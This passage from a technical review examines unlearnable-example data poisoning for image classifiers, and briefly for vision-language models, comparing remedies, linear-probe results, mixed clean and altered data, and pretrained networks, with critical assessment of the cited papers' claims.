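On CIFAR-100, the combined treatment seems to remove most of the harm within the frequencies it keeps. With 30% of frequencies kept, the network reached 52.58% accuracy after training on blurred and randomly sharpened images, and 54.16% after training on clean images with the same frequencies removed. Training on clean images with all frequencies gave 72.80%, so most of the remaining gap comes from losing fine detail.

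Kim and Sandoval-Segura also applied the treatment to other cues. Accuracy rose from 31.05% to 87.03% for OPS and from 18.41% to 67.23% for autoregressive noise, but only from 14.04% to 23.17% for four flat blocks of colour. Keeping 40% of the frequencies along each side reduces a single dot to roughly a sixth of its contrast, but the flat blocks consist mostly of low frequencies, which the treatment keeps.

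### Looking for simple cues in general

Zhu and colleagues tried to counter many cues at once by removing whatever a simple network can learn. They added adversarial noise computed against a two-layer network, then trained with random crops, colour changes and occasional greyscale. This raised accuracy to 88.01% for error-minimising noise, 93.51% for the sixteen flat blocks and 80.20% for autoregressive noise. Accuracy reached only 61.19% for error-maximising noise, compared with 84.75% for adversarial training, possibly because that noise consists of features that networks also need for normal images.

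They use the same idea to detect unlearnable data. If a linear model or a two-layer network classifies more than 70% of the training images correctly, they flag the dataset. The two-layer network reached 57.33% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on every altered version in their main comparison. But this works only if the original task is hard for a simple network. A linear model can classify about nine in ten handwritten digits correctly, so the test would flag even an unaltered digit dataset.

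Some new kinds of noise are also designed to defeat particular remedies. Entangled Features is aimed at adversarial training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, networks trained on its images reached 83.10% accuracy with ordinary training, 73.61% with adversarial training and 90.84% with Zhu and colleagues' own strong augmentation. *When Priors Backfire* introduces BAIT, which targets networks pretrained on ImageNet. BAIT kept accuracy close to chance over a wide range of JPEG settings, whereas training on clean images gave between 73.95% and 82.64%. If BAIT is class-wise, as Zhang and colleagues list it, orthogonal projection would be a more informative test than JPEG.

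*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes the general goal as finding a transformation that removes the shortcut and recovers the useful features. Nothing in the training images marks which features are shortcuts and which are useful. A remedy can only target features that are faint, confined to a small area, easy for a linear model to learn or high in frequency, and useful features can have any of these properties too. The grass behind a cow is a strong cue that covers much of the picture and includes low frequencies, so a network could still rely on it after every remedy described here. If accuracy recovers under a remedy, that is evidence that the network had used the kind of cue the remedy disrupts, but if accuracy doesn't recover, the network may still be using a different kind of shortcut.

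## What the networks still learn, and what follows for generalisation

A network that fails on clean images may never have learned what the objects look like, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight in its answers. The remedies described so far cannot show which is true, because they all retrain the network on changed images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead examined networks already trained on unlearnable data.

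### Fitting a new last layer

A ResNet-18 reduces an image to 512 numbers, its features, and a final linear layer turns these into a score for each class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained such networks on unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 for 60 passes and saved the weights after every pass. They then tested each saved version in four steps:

1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. Compute the features of 5,000 clean training images, a tenth of the training set, and rescale each feature to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
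3. Fit a new last layer that predicts the correct labels from these features.
4. Measure accuracy on the clean test images.

The frozen layers learn nothing from the clean images, so a high score means that their features were already useful. Even layers with random weights pass on some information about colours and edges, so the table starts with an untrained network. The table reports the best score among the saved versions.

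| Training images | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% | 35.69% | 48.08% | 37.40% |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% | 30.47% | 36.32% | 44.90% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% | 37.84% | 41.08% | 49.57% |
| One-pixel shortcut (OPS) | 47.70% | 39.63% | 52.02% | 56.04% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% | 36.98% | 40.12% | 60.53% |
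| One random pattern per class | 66.79% | 72.08% | 62.19% | 55.58% |
| Error-maximising noise | 69.99% | 64.73% | 71.70% | 68.97% |

When trained on OPS data, the ResNet-18 learned features that scored about 12 points higher than those of an untrained network. With class-wise error-minimising noise, its features scored slightly lower than an untrained network's. Sample-wise error-minimising noise gave a small gain, but this is doubtful because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues put the score for an untrained network's features at 40% elsewhere in the paper.

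The ResNet-18 scores highest with error-maximising noise, probably because it learns real features but links them to the wrong labels, and a new last layer can correct those links. These features kept improving throughout training.

Autoregressive noise and the random patterns contain nothing of the objects, and the networks' features were most useful after the first few passes, then got worse with further training on the noise. Choosing the best of 60 versions by accuracy on the test images therefore overstates the result. For several other class-wise cues, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that a new last layer could not match random features. This presumably applies to later stages of training, since some of those cues did beat the baseline at their best.

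They also point out that every network trained on altered images had a lower test loss than the untrained one after the last layer was replaced. This is weak evidence that the networks learned useful features. Giving all ten classes the same probability results in a loss of 2.30. The layer fitted to the untrained network's random features had a higher loss, 2.38, even though it classified more than a third of the images correctly. It must have been very confident in many wrong answers, so the trained networks' lower losses may partly reflect less overconfidence.

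Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, and it reached 82.6%, well above every score in the table. Someone with that many clean images would therefore do better to train on them alone than to reuse features learned from the altered ones. Networks seem to learn little about the pictures from OPS, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues are right that low test accuracy does not prove that a network has learned nothing about them.

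A new last layer can only use what the final features contain, so earlier layers may hold more information. The starting weights also matter. Tsoy and Konstantinov's networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and a last layer trained on clean images undid most of the damage. So a cue may mainly stop a pretrained network from using the features it already has, but prevent an untrained one from developing them.

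The trained vision transformer had better features than its untrained version in every case, by at least 7.5 points. Its result for autoregressive noise needs checking because the paper gives the same figure for Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks.

### When only some images carry the cue

Networks learn much more about the objects when some of the training images are clean. Sadasivan and colleagues applied the class-wise blur (CUDA) to part of CIFAR-10 and compared a ResNet-18 trained on the mixture with one trained only on the clean part.

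| Share of images blurred | Clean part alone | Clean and blurred together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 93.28% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 91.34% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 89.91% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 85.61% |
| 100% | – | 18.48% |

Including 10,000 clean images in a training set of 50,000 raises accuracy from 18.48% to 85.61%. The other 40,000 images, which are blurred, add almost nothing, since training on the clean images alone gives 84.30%. When 20% or 40% of the images were blurred, including them lowered accuracy slightly, though differences of about a point may be due to chance.

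Yu and colleagues found much the same with faint noise. When 90% of the images were altered, adding them to the clean 10% raised accuracy from 82.6% to between 85.2% and 85.7%, depending on the kind of noise. When 80%, 50% or 20% were altered, adding them changed accuracy by less than two points.

Both groups count this as a success for the data owner, because the trainer gains little from the altered images. But the effect is about the same as if the owner had never published them.

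This is probably because the clean images have no cue, so the network has to learn their content or memorise them. It can then recognise objects in clean test images and still use the blur when it is present. Blurring the test images with the wrong class's filter would reveal this reliance on blur, which accuracy on clean images would not show.

Networks learn more from the altered images under adversarial training. With adversarial changes of up to 4/255, training on the clean fifth of the data alone gave 79.41% accuracy. Adding the other four-fifths raised this to 89.10% if those images had error-minimising noise, but only to 84.34% if they were blurred.

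The distribution of altered images among the classes matters more than their share of the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues altered all images in three of the ten classes. Accuracy on those three classes fell to 1.1% with error-minimising noise and 0.6% with their own synthetic patches, while accuracy on the other seven stayed around 94%. When they spread the noise over a random half of all images, overall accuracy was still about 93%.

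They also tested this on WebFace, a collection of photographs of 10,575 people, applying the synthetic patches to the training images of only 50 of them. The network recognised those 50 people in only 13.6% of their clean test photographs, compared with over 80% for everyone else. That is still far better than random guessing among 10,575 people, so the network had learned something about their faces. Clean photographs of other people may therefore hardly weaken the protection for someone who alters all their own. But the results for mixed classes suggest that much of this protection would disappear if the collector also found unaltered photographs of that person.

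### Raising the Bayes error

The method in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is meant to reduce a network's accuracy even when the altered images are mixed with clean ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with half the images altered this way reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone. When the altered half had error-minimising noise instead, accuracy was 92.51%.

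The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero when the classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to more than one. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues let all other images vote on the class of image i, with more weight for similar ones:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad \hat\beta=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_c\hat p(c\mid x_i)$$

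Here s is the similarity between two images' ResNet-18 features, and the bracket is 1 if image j belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neighbours of a dog image are two other dog images, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, and one cat image, with a similarity of 0.3. Dogs get 80% of the vote, and the image adds 0.2 to the sum of errors. If noise changes the similarities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the vote is tied, and the image adds 0.5.

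The method repeatedly changes the images to raise this estimate, keeping every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. For CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. The altered images may act like mislabelled ones, because their features resemble those of other classes but their labels stay the same. That would explain the harm in a mixture better than a shortcut would, but the paper does not test this explanation.

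The word "provably" in the title promises more than the theorems deliver. One theorem guarantees that the procedure, with small enough steps, does not lower the estimate. Another limits the difference between the estimate and the true Bayes error, but the limit contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\sigma^{d/2}}$$

where σ is the distance over which images count as similar and d is the number of features. With 512 features and σ = 0.5, the factor σ^(d/2) is 2⁻²⁵⁶, which makes the limit far too large to be useful.

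People can still recognise the altered pictures, so the best possible classifier could too, and the true Bayes error must still be low. The rise in the estimated error mainly reflects how one ResNet-18 represents the images. It also cannot explain the full effect. An error of 24.53% would still allow about 75% accuracy, but a ResNet-18 trained only on altered images reached 28.12%.

The mixture result does not depend on the theorems, and a loss of more than 21 points is too large to dismiss. But the half-and-half mixture is an unusually favourable case, with accuracy about 23 points lower than with error-minimising noise, compared with an average advantage of about 8 points over all settings. The experiment is worth repeating with the same clean half and several training methods.

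### Starting from a pretrained network

Pretraining gives a network useful features before it encounters the cue. Sadasivan and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 on blurred CIFAR-10 images for 15 epochs. It reached 42.42% accuracy on clean test images, more than twice the accuracy from training from scratch, but the same procedure with clean training images gave 94.19%.

Training only a new last layer on the blurred images, with the pretrained layers frozen, gave an accuracy of 48.22%. The frozen features cannot have deteriorated, so the last layer must have used traces of the blur already in them. This fits the finding that pretrained networks retain traces of cameras and image processing. The score may also be low partly because features learned from larger photographs do not suit 32 × 32 images well.

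*When Priors Backfire* tested faint noise more widely, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Transferable Unlearnable Examples and Game Unlearnable Examples are two more kinds of optimised noise.

| Training images | ResNet-18 from scratch | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Pretrained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10% | 86.48% |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67% | 82.72% | 85.68% |
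| Robust Error-Minimization | 15.18% | 74.46% | 85.06% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% | 57.54% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 54.20% | 65.00% |
| Game Unlearnable Examples | 13.25% | 23.17% | 71.42% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 14.82% |

Most of the noises lose much of their effect, and Transferable Unlearnable Examples lose nearly all of it. This supports the availability explanation. A network that can already recognise animals and vehicles has little left to learn to classify the pictures, so the noise no longer offers a much quicker way to reduce the loss.

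However, the two ResNet-18 columns may differ in more than their starting weights. The pretrained networks were trained with a small learning rate of 0.001, which could by itself help preserve existing features. The figures without pretraining for error-minimising noise and the synthetic patches also exactly match those in the original papers, so they may come from different training settings.

Two further experiments give better evidence that the pretrained features matter. When the researchers replaced more and more of the ResNet-18's pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy on clean images fell steadily. In the other experiment, which used CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, accuracy was 48.58% after pretraining on the photographs in CIFAR-100 but 28.33% after pretraining on house numbers. Features learned from similar pictures seem to protect more against the noise, although a network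 pretrained on house numbers might also do worse with clean training images.

Freezing only the first or only the second of the ResNet-18's four groups of layers raised accuracy for several kinds of noise. The rise was especially large for Game Unlearnable Examples, whose effect apparently depends on changing the earliest layers. Freezing the third or fourth group lowered accuracy.

These tests did not include OPS or the class-wise blur. Earlier training did not fully protect networks against either, so the protection may not extend to stronger cues.

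### A cue that overrides the picture

To make its noise strong enough to mislead pretrained networks, BAIT alternates between two steps:

1. Train the surrogate for a step on images that have their own class's noise and their correct labels.
2. Adjust the noise so that adding it to a picture from another class makes the surrogate predict the noise's class.

For example, adding the frog noise to a picture of a truck should make the surrogate classify it as a frog. The method starts with the wrong classes that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, continues with random classes, and ends with the least similar ones. The published frog pictures have both the frog noise and the label "frog", so the noise still marks the correct class. The search only makes the noise strong enough to outweigh the features the network already has.

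BAIT's search for an override seems to matter more than its pretrained surrogate. When the researchers made ordinary error-minimising noise using a surrogate with the same ImageNet weights, the pretrained ResNet-18 still reached 59.84% accuracy, compared with 14.40% for BAIT.

But BAIT also does little harm when clean images are mixed with the altered ones. With 90% of the images altered, the pretrained network reached 71.88% accuracy, compared with 67.57% when trained on only the clean 10%. Even though the cue was designed to override the content of the images, it did not stop the network from learning that content when a tenth of the images were clean.

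### Models that combine images and text

Large vision-language models answer questions about a picture in words, and most start from extensively pretrained parts. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Learn*, give two reasons why a cue planted only in the image may not work on them. The text may already reveal much of the answer, and the model may recognise the picture from its earlier training.

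Their method, MMGuard, therefore adds faint noise to the image and a short trigger to the text, and optimises both to make the correct answer easy to predict. Extra terms in the optimisation direct the model's attention towards the noise and the trigger and away from the original content. Zhao and colleagues tested it on nine open models and six datasets and report that fine-tuning on the altered data consistently lowered performance. They also report that the method still works when the altered data is mixed with other data, which would set it apart from most of the noises for image classifiers.

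In November, *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) still described research on such models as limited. It suggests that these models may resist existing unlearnable data better than models like CLIP, and attributes this to their more comprehensive training and larger capacity. The two explanations need separate tests because larger models usually also have more pretraining.

### When a planted cue takes over

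Using a larger network did not by itself prevent shortcut learning in the classification experiments. With the synthetic patches, Yu and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 14.9% for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, about as low as for the shallower ResNet-18. On a hundred ImageNet classes, the two networks reached 10.8% and 11.0%. Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy did not improve steadily with network size on OPS data. All these networks started from random weights and are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

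For most of the planted cues, the share of a class's images that had the cue mattered much more. Networks learned the cue instead of the object when every image of a class had it, but the cue did little harm when at least a tenth of the images in each class were clean. Yet Shah and colleagues' networks relied entirely on a simple feature that was wrong for 5% of their artificial examples, and memorised the exceptions. The networks trained on mixtures of clean and cued images could also have memorised the clean ones, but they learned the objects instead. Random crops and flips make memorising harder, and an object may be easier to learn than the complex features in Shah and colleagues' data. So how common a cue must be before a network relies on it depends on what else the network can learn, and how easily.

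This helps to explain why cues in ordinary photographs rarely make accuracy collapse. In PASCAL VOC, for example, only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag. But unlike the clean images in these mixtures, photographs that lack a natural cue are not a random sample of their class. A collection may have many pictures of cows on grass and only a few of cows on beaches, with the beach pictures all taken from a distance. A network could learn those few without learning to recognise a cow close up on sand.

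Test images from the same collection would have the same gap, so high accuracy on them would not show which cue the network uses. A fair test would need pictures of cows without grass and of grass without cows that are otherwise similar to the training images.
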